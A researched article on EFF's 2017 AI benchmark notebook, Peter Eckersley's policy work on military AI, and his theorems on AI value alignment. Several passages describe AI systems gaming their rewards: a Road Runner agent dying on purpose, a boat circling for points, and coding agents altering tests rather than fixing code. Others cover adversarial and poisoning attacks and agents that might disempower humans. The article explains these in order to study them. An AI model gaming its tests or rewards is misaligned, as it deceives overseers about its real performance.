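# The EFF AI Progress Measurement project and Peter Eckersley's AI policy work

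## The 2017 project to measure AI progress: origins, method and results

The EFF AI Progress Measurement project was a public online notebook that recorded the scores of artificial intelligence (AI) systems on more than a hundred tests, from labelling photographs to playing Atari games. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital civil-liberties group, launched it in June 2017, and updates ended the same year. Peter Eckersley, EFF's chief computer scientist, led the work. He also wrote EFF's papers on military AI, proved results about machines with uncertain goals and co-founded the AI Objectives Institute, a research lab, before he died in September 2022.

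EFF has worked on privacy and free expression online since 1990. It goes to court, writes software and publishes its policy positions on its blog, Deeplinks. Eckersley's earlier work there was mostly about security and tracking. He helped create Let's Encrypt, a service that gives websites free certificates for encrypted connections, and Privacy Badger, a browser extension that stops advertisers from tracking people between sites.

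The project measured AI progress using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing AI systems, usually a dataset with a scoring rule. One for speech recognition might consist of recordings with correct transcripts, and the score is the share of words a system gets wrong. Because the recordings stay the same, a result from 2012 can be compared directly with one from 2017.

### The grant and the aim

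Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker interested in the risks of advanced AI, funded the project. After conversations with Eckersley in 2015 and 2016, it recommended $199,000 in November 2016 for preliminary work on policy questions that progress in AI would raise. It cited his background in technology policy and advocacy as the reason for backing him.

Benchmark scores were scattered at the time across research papers, blog posts and a few websites that each covered one subfield. When EFF announced the notebook on Deeplinks, it wrote that there was no good single place to look them up, and that its own interest was mainly in policy. It wanted to know which types of AI it had to start engaging with "on legal, political, and technical safety fronts". The idea was that a group like EFF should spot a problem before the technology is widespread. Eckersley and his co-author Yomna Nasser, also at EFF,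 wrote in the project's documentation that they didn't know when artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the full range of human abilities) would arrive, and that the project was not meant to find out.

### How the notebook worked

*Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) is a Jupyter notebook, a web document that mixes text, program code and graphs. It arranges its contents on three levels. A problem is an ability, such as recognising what is in a picture. A metric is one way of testing that ability, usually a benchmark. A measurement is the score that one system got on that metric on a given date. Problems can contain subproblems, which are either easier cases or things a system must manage first. For example, answering questions about a picture is a subproblem of image classification, which is a subproblem of vision.

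Each problem could have tags. Some named a field ("vision", "language", "safety"), while others compared the task with human ability. The tag "agi" marked tasks that most capable humans can do, so an AGI could too. "Super" marked tasks that only the very best humans, or human organisations, can do, and "verysuper" marked tasks that nobody can do yet. The authors admitted that human performance is a "very arbitrary standard", but it is at least a familiar one. The "agi" tag was used for 27 problems, "super" for two and "verysuper" for none.

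Much of the notebook's data came from at least eight earlier collections, including Rodrigo Benenson's tables of computer-vision results, the Swedish Computer Chess Association's records, Katja Grace's study of algorithmic progress, and a list kept by Jack Clark and Miles Brundage. Eckersley and Nasser typed in many other results by hand. They also wrote scrapers, small programs that extract data from web pages or, for Atari, from tables pasted from research papers. Anyone could propose additions through GitHub, a site for sharing code, and a handful of outside researchers did.

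Under the entry rules, contributors were to favour results that were at or near the best at the time, and to date each one by the first version of the paper that reported it. Eckersley and Nasser conceded that they had not carefully checked the dates of roughly the first hundred entries. They also did not record training speed or efficiency, though they said they would love to.

ImageNet shows what a finished metric looked like. It was a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. A program got five guesses per photograph, and its error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. Eckersley and Nasser recorded this series, shown here without one entry from 2015 that they listed as withdrawn:

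| Date | System | Error |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | NEC UIUC | 0.282 |
| October 2011 | XRCE | 0.258 |
| October 2012 | AlexNet | 0.164 |
| November 2013 | Clarifai | 0.117 |
| August 2014 | VGG | 0.074 |
| December 2015 | MSRA | 0.036 |
| September 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 0.030 |
| July 2017 | SE-ResNet152 | 0.023 |

The biggest drop in error came with AlexNet, the neural network that led most of the field to switch to deep learning. In 2015, mach error on this test fell below the usual estimate for a person, about 0.05. The notebook labels the metric "solved", as it did any metric once a system had reached the target set for it, often human performance.

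### What the totals consist of

A copy of the project saved in 2017 ends with a count of 57 problems, 129 metrics (61 of them solved) and 1,636 measurements. Of the 57 problems, 34 had no metric. Nearly half of the listed metrics were solved, but this does not show that AI had finished nearly half of what researchers knew how to test.

The notebook counted every Atari game as its own metric, which raised the share of metrics that were solved. Of the 129 metrics, 61 were solved, but Atari games supplied 58 of the total and 46 of the solved ones. (One game, Pitfall, is listed twice under different spellings, both unsolved.) Without the Atari games, 15 of 71 metrics were solved, or about a fifth. Under the "agi" tag, 56 of 112 metrics were solved, and 46 of those 56 were Atari games.

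The other 15 are five speech-recognition tests, four image datasets, chess, Go, a reading test made of very simple stories, two fairness metrics and one privacy metric. The fairness and privacy metrics have no scores, and the authors manually marked them as solved. Of the 56 metrics outside Atari that were not marked as solved, only 15 are marked "not solved", and the other 41 have a question mark. For most of its metrics outside video games, then, the notebook did not record whether machines had reached the target.

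None of this makes the individual scores wrong, but the count depended on how people had chosen to build tests. By 2017 they had built many of them from Atari games, because those were easy to run and came with a score.

### The safety list

The gap mattered most for safety, one of the three things EFF had said it wanted to learn about. Eleven problems were tagged "safety", and none was solved. They had only five metrics, all datasets for detecting pedestrians from a car, and the project team had left a note to import the scores later. The other safety problems had no metrics. Two of these problems need explaining because they come up throughout the later debate.

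An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often invisibly to people, so that an AI system misclassifies it. An image classifier computes a score for each possible label from the values of the pixels. An attacker with a copy of the system can work out whether to raise or lower each value to increase the score for a wrong label. Each change is too small to see, but the effects add up over many thousands of pixels. A picture of a panda can still look like a panda to a person while the system labels it as something else with high confidence. Eckersley and Nasser tagged this problem "agi", reasoning that humans have significant resistance to such tricks.

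Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. It is a particular danger in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and learns to do more of whatever earns points, without access to what its designers meant the points to reward. The notebook's example comes from 2017 work by Saunders and colleagues on Road Runner, an Atari game in which the player runs from a coyote through a series of levels. Eckersley and Nasser described an agent that deliberately gets itself killed near the end of level 1 to stay there, because it can earn more points on that level than on level 2, especially before it has learned to play level 2 well. In the experiment, a human overseer who could intervene during training fixed the problem.

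The EFF team left the "agi" tag off reward hacking. They wrote that people are only partly resistant to it, and that addiction looks like a case where that resistance fails.

Road Runner is also one of the 46 Atari games labeled "solved", because a different system had beaten the human score. But the metric measures only points, which the suicidal agent was good at collecting.

### How much "solved" meant

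For speech recognition, the notebook's "solved" label was accurate about the benchmarks but a poor guide to the ability itself. A forecast by Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose data the notebook had merged, provides a fairly clean check. He had put 60% on speech recognition being essentially solved by the end of 2017. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he marked himself wrong because noise, accents and several people talking at once still defeated the best systems. Five speech metrics in the notebook were solved by then, but they mostly used clean recordings of people reading aloud. The tests with noisy speech had question marks.

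Brundage's review also includes a caution from Marc Bellemare, an expert on Atari games. The latest record scores came from systems that used far more computing power, he said, so comparing them with older scores partly measured how much hardware researchers had. The notebook had no place to record computing power.

Fairness is where the label holds up worst. Suppose a bank uses a program to predict which borrowers will default. Eckersley and Nasser listed three standards such a program might meet across, say, ethnic groups:

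- equal false-positive rates, so that good borrowers in each group are equally likely to get a wrongful prediction of default
- equal false-positive and false-negative rates, so that the program also misses defaulters equally often in each group
- equal shares of each group receiving a given prediction

They marked metrics for the first two as solved. What stood behind each mark was a link to a paper with a method.

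Eckersley and Nasser's names for the standards are partly wrong. They called equal false-positive rates "equal opportunity", which matches the paper they linked, Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), as long as "positive" means the bad outcome. They called equal rates of both errors "demographic parity". Hardt and colleagues call that "equalized odds" and use "demographic parity" for equal shares, which Eckersley and Nasser called "affirmative action". The mistake may come from the paper they linked for "demographic parity", by Zemel and colleagues (2013), whose goal is equal shares.

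The naming is a small matter next to the conflict between the standards. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan in 2016, and Chouldechova in 2017, proved that common fairness criteria cannot all hold together except in special cases. Chouldechova's version rests on one line of algebra. Let p be the share of a group that will default, FPR and FNR the false-positive and false-negative rates, and PPV the share of people with a prediction of default who really do default. Then for any group:

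FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a prediction of default is right 80% of the time in both groups, and the program misses 30% of defaulters in both. If half of one group defaults, its false-positive rate is 17.5%. If a fifth of the other group defaults, its rate is about 4.4%. Good borrowers in the first group are then four times as likely to be wrongly turned away, and better engineering can't change that while the other numbers stay the same. The bank can equalise the error rates, but then a prediction of default will be right more often in one group than in the other.

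Two of the notebook's own standards also conflict. If both error rates are equal across groups but the groups default at different rates, the share of people receiving each prediction must also differ between groups, unless the program is no better than chance. So "solved" could mean at most that a bank had a method for meeting a criterion it had already picked. Choosing the criterion is a political and legal question, the sort EFF set out to find. The earlier of the two proofs had been public for about nine months when the notebook launched. Eckersley later worked on impossibility theorems in ethics.

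### What became of it

Eckersley and Nasser had hoped that the notebook would become a self-sustaining community effort backed by several organisations, but it didn't. EFF has archived the page, with a notice that it was active during 2017 and has not been updated since. The documentation's answer to a question about missing datasets suggests why: there were "a tiny number of us" and the task was large. Keeping up with all of machine learning partly by hand was probably never going to work for long on one modest grant.

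Others began using the project's data within months. The first AI Index, a yearly report on AI from a group at Stanford, came out in November 2017, and Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017) lists EFF among the report's data providers.

The longest-lasting use of the notebook was in economics. In *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries* (2017), Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans used its scores to study which jobs AI would affect. They calculated a rate of progress for each of the notebook's 16 categories, setting it to zero where EFF had little or no data on past progress, and linked the categories to the abilities that different occupations need. As a check, they tested whether occupations with more AI progress were also more likely to have their official descriptions slated for revision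 by the US government. The correlation was 0.07, which was statistically significant but tiny.

Their better-known measure drops the scores. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, kept only ten of EFF's categories, those with recorded progress since 2010, such as image recognition, translation and real-time video games. They then asked online workers how closely each category relates to each of 52 human abilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding up the ten answers gives an ability's exposure, Aⱼ. If every answer for an ability were 0.5, its exposure would be 5. The exposure of an occupation k is a weighted average over its abilities:

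AIOEₖ = Σⱼ(Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) / Σⱼ(Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

Here Lⱼₖ is the level of the ability that the occupation requires, and Iⱼₖ is how important the ability is to that occupation. Both come from a US Department of Labor database. Dividing by the total weight keeps jobs that need a wide range of abilities, like surgery, from scoring high for that reason alone. "Exposure" doesn't distinguish between AI replacing workers and AI helping them.

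This measure depends less on EFF's choice of categories than it seems to. After ChatGPT appeared, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) recalculated it in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, using only language modelling out of the ten categories. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.979. Telemarketers replaced genetic counsellors in first place, but the overall ranking barely changed. The likely reason, which the three researchers had given in 2021, is that people see all the categories as related mainly to cognitive abilities, so desk jobs score highest whichever categories are used.

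The measure is still widely used. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, used it to list the most and least exposed occupations. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026) used it alongside a newer score in a study of working conditions. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combines it with four other sources in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (August 2026), which sorts 831 occupations into four levels of exposure to help with career planning. BLS warns that the three theoretical sources it used, including this measure, assume AI abilities no later than mid-2023.

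At least one group used the scores directly. In *AI Unboxed and Jobs*, Engberg, Görg and colleagues (2024) built a year-by-year exposure index for 2010 to 2023 from EFF's data and from Papers With Code, a larger website of benchmark results. They called the two the most comprehensive public collections they knew of. EFF's notebook had by then gone more than six years without an update, which suggests that others had put little effort into collecting such results.

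The notebook's assessment of programming has dated the most. Eckersley and Nasser called writing programs from descriptions in ordinary language "a very unsolved problem". In the best test they could find, a system had to read the text of a card from a fantasy card game and write the few lines of code that would make the card work. In 2026 AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. The research group Epoch AI now does much of the tracking of such progress. It runs its own benchmarks and combines results from many other benchmarks on a single scale.

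## What Eckersley and EFF said about AI risk, 2015 to 2018

Eckersley came to AI from computer security, and most of his worries about it were those of a security engineer, such as someone stealing the program, fooling it, or taking over the machine it runs on. He described many of them in conversations with Open Philanthropy, which published notes from at least three. The notes are the interviewers' summaries, not transcripts, and many of the points are unattributed. They are a fair guide to what he was thinking about, but poor evidence of EFF's views.

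### The conversations with Open Philanthropy

The conversation in May 2015 began with surveillance, an area EFF knew well. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley* (2015), the US National Security Agency appeared to be storing all email for at least some time, and its analysts needed a warrant to read messages that were clearly between Americans. But the agency's lawyers may have allowed machine-learning systems to work out which accounts it should request warrants for. If so, a machine would have searched people's mail before any judge approved a search. EFF was pushing for a court ruling against this, so Eckersley was stating EFF's position as well as his own.

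He was more speculative about armed drones. A drone with a network connection can switch itself off when it receives a certain code, and the code could require several keyholders to agree. But someone could steal the keys, or the drone's operator could disable the function by shorting a fuse or wrapping the antennae in aluminium foil. Eckersley thought a strong norm of having a human approve each strike might help too, but not if the human approved everything the software proposed. He returned to that problem in 2018.

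In August 2015, Eckersley talked only about security. He expected that an AI system guarding a network would have weaknesses similar to those of a human guard, who can be talked into opening the door, and that they would be hard to find before an attack. Even a well-behaved AI would run on vulnerable computer hardware, which he believed engineers would have to rebuild from the ground up. His example in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley* (2015) is the chip that connects a mobile phone to the network, which has well-documented bugs that let an attacker take over the phone remotely.

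Jeremy Gillula, a technologist at EFF, joined him in May 2016. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016) deals largely with the theft of AI programs. If a program communicates freely with the internet, protecting it from thieves is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Disconnecting it helps, but does not reliably stop the best-resourced attackers. The notes estimate that a company would need about ten years to build adequate defences, but don't attribute the estimate to either man. Gillula expected progress to be gradual, with one or two years' warning of important developments. If both estimates are right, a company that waited for the warning before starting work would finish its defences about eight or nine years too late.

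The two also differed a little on openness. Eckersley thought AI programs should be shared openly only if there was some assurance that they wouldn't face strong evolutionary dynamics. The 2015 notes help explain this. They describe a scenario in which some computer copies of human brains reproduce as much as they can. Those copies would come to outnumber the rest and might end up owning everything without violence. An aggressive AI that anyone could download and copy might spread the same way. Gillula added that a program running only on its owner's special hardware may be less risky to share, because other people can't easily run it.

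Little of this appears in the notes as EFF policy, apart from the objection to machine searches of email. In 2016 EFF considered AI safety "an experimental area" but was open to contract work on certain issues. Eckersley thought he might publish a paper on AI safety through another institution.

### Hacking machines, patents and malicious use

EFF first warned about automated attacks that August, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest in which programs broke into each other's computers and patched their own without human help. Eckersley, Gillula and the EFF lawyer Nate Cardozo wrote EFF's post on the contest, according to Nextgov's *A word of caution for DARPA's cyber challenge champ* (2016). They liked the research because automatic patching could help defenders, who have to fix every serious flaw while an attacker needs only one. But they feared a worm (a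 program that copies itself from computer to computer) that finds new flaws as it spreads. Automatic patching would not stop it, because many cheap connected devices can't receive updates.

Under the heading "Precautions, Not Prohibitions", they asked researchers to consider what would happen if a tool leaked, and to hold a meeting like the 1975 one at Asilomar, where geneticists discussed the safety of their own experiments. They did not want the government to step in. They also conceded that the contest's programs posed little danger, because DARPA had built a special operating system for them to attack.

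Engadget's *Hacking and AI* (2016) called the post panicked. It objected that people with bad intentions don't follow rules and that the contest was only a glorified search for bugs. The first objection is partly right, because precautions can keep a careful laboratory from leaking its tools but can't stop a criminal from building some. EFF had acknowledged this when it wrote that plenty of actors could do such research. Engadget also predicted that real AI hackers would arrive around 2050, but by 2025 AI systems were finding and exploiting flaws in real software.

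In September 2017 EFF gave its "Stupid Patent of the Month" award to a food company, Hampton Creek, for a patent on using machine learning to analyse proteins. The patent's claims list standard methods, and EFF compared them to the contents page of an introductory textbook. EFF worried that everyone would rush to patent known techniques in narrow fields, leaving start-ups to navigate the resulting patents. Google already had a patent on dropout, a common way of training neural networks, that runs until 2032. Eckersley went further in an interview with Catherine Saez for *Patenting Artificial Intelligence Might Hamper Progress, EFF Says* (2018). He said patents weren't helping the field "in the slightest" and predicted that within five to ten years patent trolls would be claiming the techniques that researchers were then publishing freely.

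EFF had a limited part in a much better-known report on deliberate misuse, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), which drew on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017. Eckersley is fifth of the 26 authors, who are listed in order of contribution, and EFF is one of the institutions on the cover. The report also reproduces the notebook's ImageNet graph.

Its central argument is that AI can reduce the work an attack takes. A criminal who writes a convincing fraudulent email has to research the recipient, so such attacks are effective but few. If AI does the research, the criminal can send thousands. More people can then carry out attacks, and more people are worth attacking. The group wanted policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to let possible misuse influence what they work on. They also wanted the field to borrow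 practices from computer security and bring more kinds of experts into the discussion. They proposed several ideas for further study, including assessing the risks of some research before publishing it, which is closer to Eckersley's conditional view of openness than to his complaint about patents. When EFF co-released the report, it highlighted its own concern that computers are too insecure to be a good place to run important machine-learning systems.

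Brundage and colleagues did not cover the threat of ever-faster autonomous weapons causing conflicts to spiral out of control, though they called it real and urgent. Eckersley addressed it six months later, after a dispute at Google.

### Project Maven and Google's principles

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used machine learning to interpret drone video, and Google was a contractor. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in the *New York Times* that more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter of protest. According to the Arms Control Association, the number later reached about 4,000, and a dozen people resigned.

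Google described the work as "for non-offensive uses only". EFF read the public record differently: the software would flag people and objects for a human to review, and in some cases a missile strike would follow. Its post, which Eckersley promoted on Slashdot, a technology news site, did not tell companies never to take military work. It asked them to find out four things first:

- whether strong, binding international agreements on military AI are possible
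- whether a process with enough expertise and independence exists to study the dangers before, during and after the work
- whether the military agency will commit to not using AI for autonomous offensive weapons, and to engineering any defensive ones so that they don't cause accidental harm or escalation
- whether an independent ethics board can oversee the project, with the power to veto parts of it and to make problems public

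Taken literally, this list would have ruled out most contracts of this kind, because no company could secure the first item alone and few armed forces would let an outside board veto a weapons project. EFF said that Google's work on Maven had no such safeguards in any public or accountable form.

Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June 2018 it published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, a policy it changed in 2025. EFF called the principles a good first step and recommended that other companies consider similar ones, but it had reservations. Google had promised to respect "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", but countries had not agreed on how those apply to AI. EFF wanted Google to avoid building AI surveillance systems altogether, or at least to hold them to a stricter standard than most governments follow in practice. It also objected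 that Google would be judging its own compliance. BloombergQuint's *What Google's AI Principles Left Out* (2018) reported that Eckersley had made the same point to Gizmodo, calling for a commitment to independent review.

Meanwhile, other EFF staff were writing about algorithms that governments already used. EFF's 2018 post on algorithmic decisions lists five questions to ask before adopting one: whether it could hurt people, whether the data can support it, whether it is fair, how people will use the results, and whether those affected have any say. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials wanted to predict child abuse but had too few records of the most serious cases. Instead, they had the program predict whether someone would report the family again and whether the child would enter foster care. Both depend partly on who gets reported, and people reported black and biracial families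 three and a half times as often as white ones. The score was supposed to be one factor among several, but caseworkers began deferring to it and stopped correcting for the bias in the reports. Eckersley had raised the same problem about drone pilots who approve every target.

### The white paper on military AI

In August 2018 EFF published its fullest statement on AI risk, *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley 2018). It was meant for military planners and defence contractors, who EFF said might find the objections of Google's employees hard to understand. EFF also had to reach them because persuading companies would not be enough. Google could refuse military work, but governments had plenty of money and could hire companies that cared less about public opinion.

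In a footnote, Eckersley mentioned an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, which had more than 24,000 signatures, but he did not join the call. He thought of AI as a category of technology, like computers, and asked which military uses were sensible. He argued for restraint mostly because it served the military's own interests. In another footnote, he asked officers, who may not expect weapons to be safe, to read "safety" as including whether an enemy could trick a system into killing its own side and whether a system could start a war by accident.

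The white paper describes four dangers, each with a limit on use.

The first is that machine-learning systems are easy to fool. By changing an object's markings, researchers had made image classifiers label a turtle as a rifle. An attacker can make such adversarial examples by testing a system's responses, without seeing inside it, and can also plant misleading examples in the training data. Even without an attacker, a classifier may behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, and it usually can't detect that they are unfamiliar. An enemy controls much of what a military sensor detects. Eckersley concluded that armed forces should not use such systems anywhere an adversary can influence the input, directly or indirectly. He thought this ruled out most command and control, but not necessarily logistics.

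The second danger is ordinary hacking. Soldiers far from a weapon may take longer to notice that an enemy has taken it over, and there may be nobody nearby to switch it off. Weapons that share code share flaws, so an attacker who can seize one drone may be able to seize all of them. Governments should therefore make computers more trustworthy before giving them more life-or-death tasks.

Eckersley next gave two examples of reward hacking in reinforcement learning. One was the suicidal Road Runner agent from the notebook, and the other was a speedboat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting bonus points and never finished the course. Both happened in games with fixed rules, whereas a battlefield has none, and an enemy there will deliberately create strange situations. He wanted no military deployment at all until researchers made "significant breakthroughs" in reliability.

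He considered the fourth danger the greatest. If two countries each have automated systems that respond to the other's movements, the systems could work as designed and still react to each other's reactions, escalating the exchange before anyone understands it. Neither country can test for this in advance without knowing what the other has built. His evidence came from two civilian cases. In 2010 a single trader helped set off a trillion-dollar stock market crash by interacting with trading algorithms, and in 2016 hijacked cameras and home routers knocked major websites offline for hours. Unlike a market crash or a website outage, a missile launch can't be reversed. Until rival powers had agreements, he advised against automation that removes humans from decisions or leaves them choosing on the basis of an algorithm's recommendations. The advice about recommendations is unusually strict,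 and would have applied to Project Maven, where a human reviewed what the software flagged.

These arguments led to six recommendations:

1. Support international agreements to prevent or control types of system that could become unstable and threaten peace.
2. Leave the lead in AI research to civilians, and use AI outside the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it), for example in maintenance and logistics.
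3. Pay for research on making AI predictable and robust.
4. Publish that research and work on it with other countries, including rivals.
5. Spend more on defending computers, both in total and relative to attacking them, and reconsider when to tell software makers about flaws that the government has found.
6. Talk to other armed forces about preventing accidental feedback loops, and build the agreed rules into weapons design.

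The first would amount to a ban on some weapons, though Eckersley didn't call it one. The fourth looks odd from a military point of view, but he argued that Russia deploying autonomous weapons that react in unexpected ways would be against American interests.

The trade press reported all this without disputing it. ITPro's *Systems 'attacking each other by accident' the greatest risk of military AI* focused on accidental war, and MeriTalk quoted the Pentagon official Brendan McCord, who had said that a new military AI centre would consider ethics and both short-term and long-term AI safety.

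The argument is weakest on cooperation. Eckersley wrote that, in game-theoretic terms, cooperation on accidental escalation is "a dominant equilibrium". A dominant strategy is best whatever the other side does, and it is doubtful that cooperation meets that test. A country that slows its missile defences so that humans can check them is safer if its rival does the same, but it may lose badly if the rival doesn't. Each side would then want to cooperate only if it trusted the other to do so.

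Trust is also harder to build here than in the precedents he cited, such as the Moscow–Washington hotline. He pointed out that preventing automated escalation takes detailed technical work while the weapons are being designed. Rivals would have to discuss how their weapons work, which a hotline never required.

### Which of its claims still hold

The first danger still appears in recent papers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists adversarial attacks and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to ignore its rules, as ways for one AI system to undermine another. It warns that conflict could become cheaper and more common if defences don't keep up. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) assumes that military AI will probably have the same weaknesses as any other AI. Neither paper tests a fielded weapon, but they give no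 sign that the problem Eckersley wanted solved first has gone away. It is harder to tell whether attackers still have the advantage in ordinary hacking, since automated tools now help both sides.

His description of reinforcement learning as "unsuited to complex real-world deployment" is out of date. Companies now use it to train agents that do a programmer's day of work. Reward hacking still happens outside video games, though. Coding agents rewarded for passing tests have sometimes altered the tests instead of fixing the program. He underestimated how useful such systems could be before anyone solved reward hacking, but he was right that their abilities could improve faster than their reliability.

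There is now some direct evidence on escalation that Eckersley didn't have. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which all five language models tested escalated simulated conflicts, even when peaceful options were available. Other studies it cites found that language models often respond more aggressively than humans in military simulations, and that their decisions in a crisis are inconsistent. This evidence supports his conclusion better than his reasoning, because he worried about systems that each work properly but go wrong together, whereas these models were often too aggressive to begin with. The agreements he wanted are also still a problem, because traditional arms control is not prepared for the risks of military AI, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

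## Eckersley's later research and the AI Objectives Institute

While writing EFF's policy papers, Eckersley was also working on the more abstract question of what kind of goal a powerful AI system should have. Most machine-learning systems have an objective function, a mathematical statement of what the system should maximise. Eckersley came to think this was the wrong design wherever the stakes are high. He presented the argument as a poster at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2017, and later turned it into a paper, *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). The grant that funded the notebook also paid for part of this work.

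### Principles that go round in a circle

An objective function puts all outcomes in a total order, so of any two, either one is better or they are equally good. This is a problem in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares worlds with different numbers of people. Philosophers have proved several impossibility theorems in the field, each showing that no ranking can satisfy all of a certain set of plausible principles.

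Eckersley used two theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, one of which builds on Derek Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox. The simplified version of the paradox below uses invented numbers for how well people's lives go, and any life above zero is worth living.

| World | Who lives in it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million people at 100 |
| 2 | the same 1 million at 100, plus 99 million at 1 |
| 3 | 100 million people at 2 |
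| 4 | 100 million people at 3 |

Four principles compare these worlds:

- Adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, doesn't make a world worse. So world 2 is at least as good as world 1.
- Making everyone equal doesn't make a world worse if total welfare also goes up. So world 3 is at least as good as world 2.
- If two worlds have equally many people, with no inequality in either, the one where everyone is better off is better. So world 4 is better than world 3. Philosophers call this Egalitarian Dominance.
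- A world of excellent lives is at least as good as a world of lives barely worth living, however many of those there are. So world 1 is at least as good as world 4.

The first three principles together make world 4 better than world 1, which the fourth rules out. Egalitarian Dominance is the only one of the four that requires "better" rather than just "at least as good". Without it there would be no contradiction, because a ranking could treat all four worlds as equally good. Eckersley's general definition of such a cycle uses "at least as good" at every step, so it needs a small correction to require "better" in at least one step.

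Eckersley argued that learning from people doesn't solve the problem, because the people who train a system also hold the conflicting principles, and any total order the system learns must violate one of them. Designers could set an exchange rate between, say, total and average welfare, but a rate that looks sensible for today's population might make the average almost irrelevant once technology allows a far larger population. He thought that letting ethical theories vote in a kind of parliament, or weighting them by probability, ran into similar difficulties.

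The remaining option is to give up one of the principles. Some philosophers do this, usually by accepting that enough barely worthwhile lives can outweigh a smaller number of excellent ones, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a machine while there was so little agreement about it. His case against total orders depends on this judgement, which is political rather than mathematical. Someone who is confident that one of the principles is false can accept the theorems and still favour a total order.

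### Leaving comparisons undecided

His first proposal was a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. This is different from calling them equal. If two jobs are equally good, a slightly higher salary makes one of them better, but someone torn between two very different careers will usually still be torn if the salary in one rises slightly. Eckersley pointed out that AI systems trained on human comparisons treated "I don't know" as a tie or as no information, and so lost this distinction.

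At least two of the principles must stay undecided. Suppose a system accepts the first three and tries to leave only the fourth undecided. The first three together already make world 4 better than world 1, which settles the question against the fourth principle. The same thing happens whichever principle is left open, because the others form a chain that settles it.

In the example, two are enough. The system can rank worlds 2, 3 and 4 and leave world 1 unranked against them. Arrhenius had considered this kind of escape, but his version involved much more uncertainty than Eckersley found necessary.

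When the system can't compare its options, it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for an option that is clearly better, treat the options as equal, or do research to break the tie. Eckersley admitted that none of these is ideal. Asking a person is practical for a system that plans hospital budgets, but much less practical for one that has to act within a second.

### Probabilities over rankings

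Eckersley also proposed that the system assign a probability to each of many complete rankings. It might then give a 70% probability that one outcome is better than another. For this approach, he proved that a cycle of n steps leaves at least one principle violated with a probability of at least 1/n.

His proof uses a series of inequalities, but there is a shorter one. Every ranking breaks at least one of the n principles. If pᵢ is the probability that principle i is broken, then

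p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≥ 1

and n numbers that add up to at least 1 can't all be smaller than 1/n. In the example with four worlds, some principle is violated with a probability of at least 25%. The result gets weaker as the cycle gets longer, and for a ten-step cycle the minimum is only 10%.

The case of three options shows both what the theorem guarantees and what it leaves out. Suppose the principles require that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. A system gives a probability of one third to each of these rankings, with the best option first:

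| Ranking | Probability | Principle it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/3 | C is better than A |
| B, C, A | 1/3 | A is better than B |
| C, A, B | 1/3 | B is better than C |

Each principle is broken with a probability of exactly one third, the lowest the theorem allows. But suppose the system is offered two options at a time and always takes the one more likely to be better. It assigns a two-thirds probability to A being better than B, B being better than C, and C being better than A. It will swap B for A, A for C, and C for B, ending where it started, so anyone who charges it a small fee per swap can take all its money.

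Eckersley warned that a system would have circular preferences if its probabilities broke his bounds. The system in the example has circular preferences even though its probabilities obey the bounds, so the decision rule matters as much as the probabilities.

One rule he suggested is to take the action most likely to be best if it beats the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision. This works when the system sees A, B and C together, because each has a one-third probability of being best, so the system asks. If the options arrive in pairs, though, each comparison is two thirds against one third, and with any required margin below a third the preferences become circular again. Another of his rules picks at random among the actions that are likely enough to be best. It will still violate principles sometimes, but not always the same ones.

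### Certainty and power

Eckersley also hoped that uncertainty would make powerful AI less dangerous to people. A common worry in AI safety is that almost any specific goal gives an agent a reason to disempower humans, because humans might get in the way. Eckersley believed that this was closely connected to moral certainty, and that an agent unsure of the right thing to do would be much more likely to tolerate other agents. He put this as two conjectures:

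1. Powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will try to disempower others in all or almost all cases.
2. Powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives.

The first is close to what many safety researchers already believed. He was less worried about goals with a natural end. An agent told to make exactly a million paperclips might keep recounting them in case it had made a mistake, but he thought designers could probably fix that by rounding its estimate of success or adding a small penalty for extra actions.

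I find the second much harder to defend.

Suppose an agent isn't sure which of several objectives is right, so it maximises their probability-weighted average. That average is itself an objective function, so the agent again has a single total order, and by the first conjecture it can be expected to try to disempower people.

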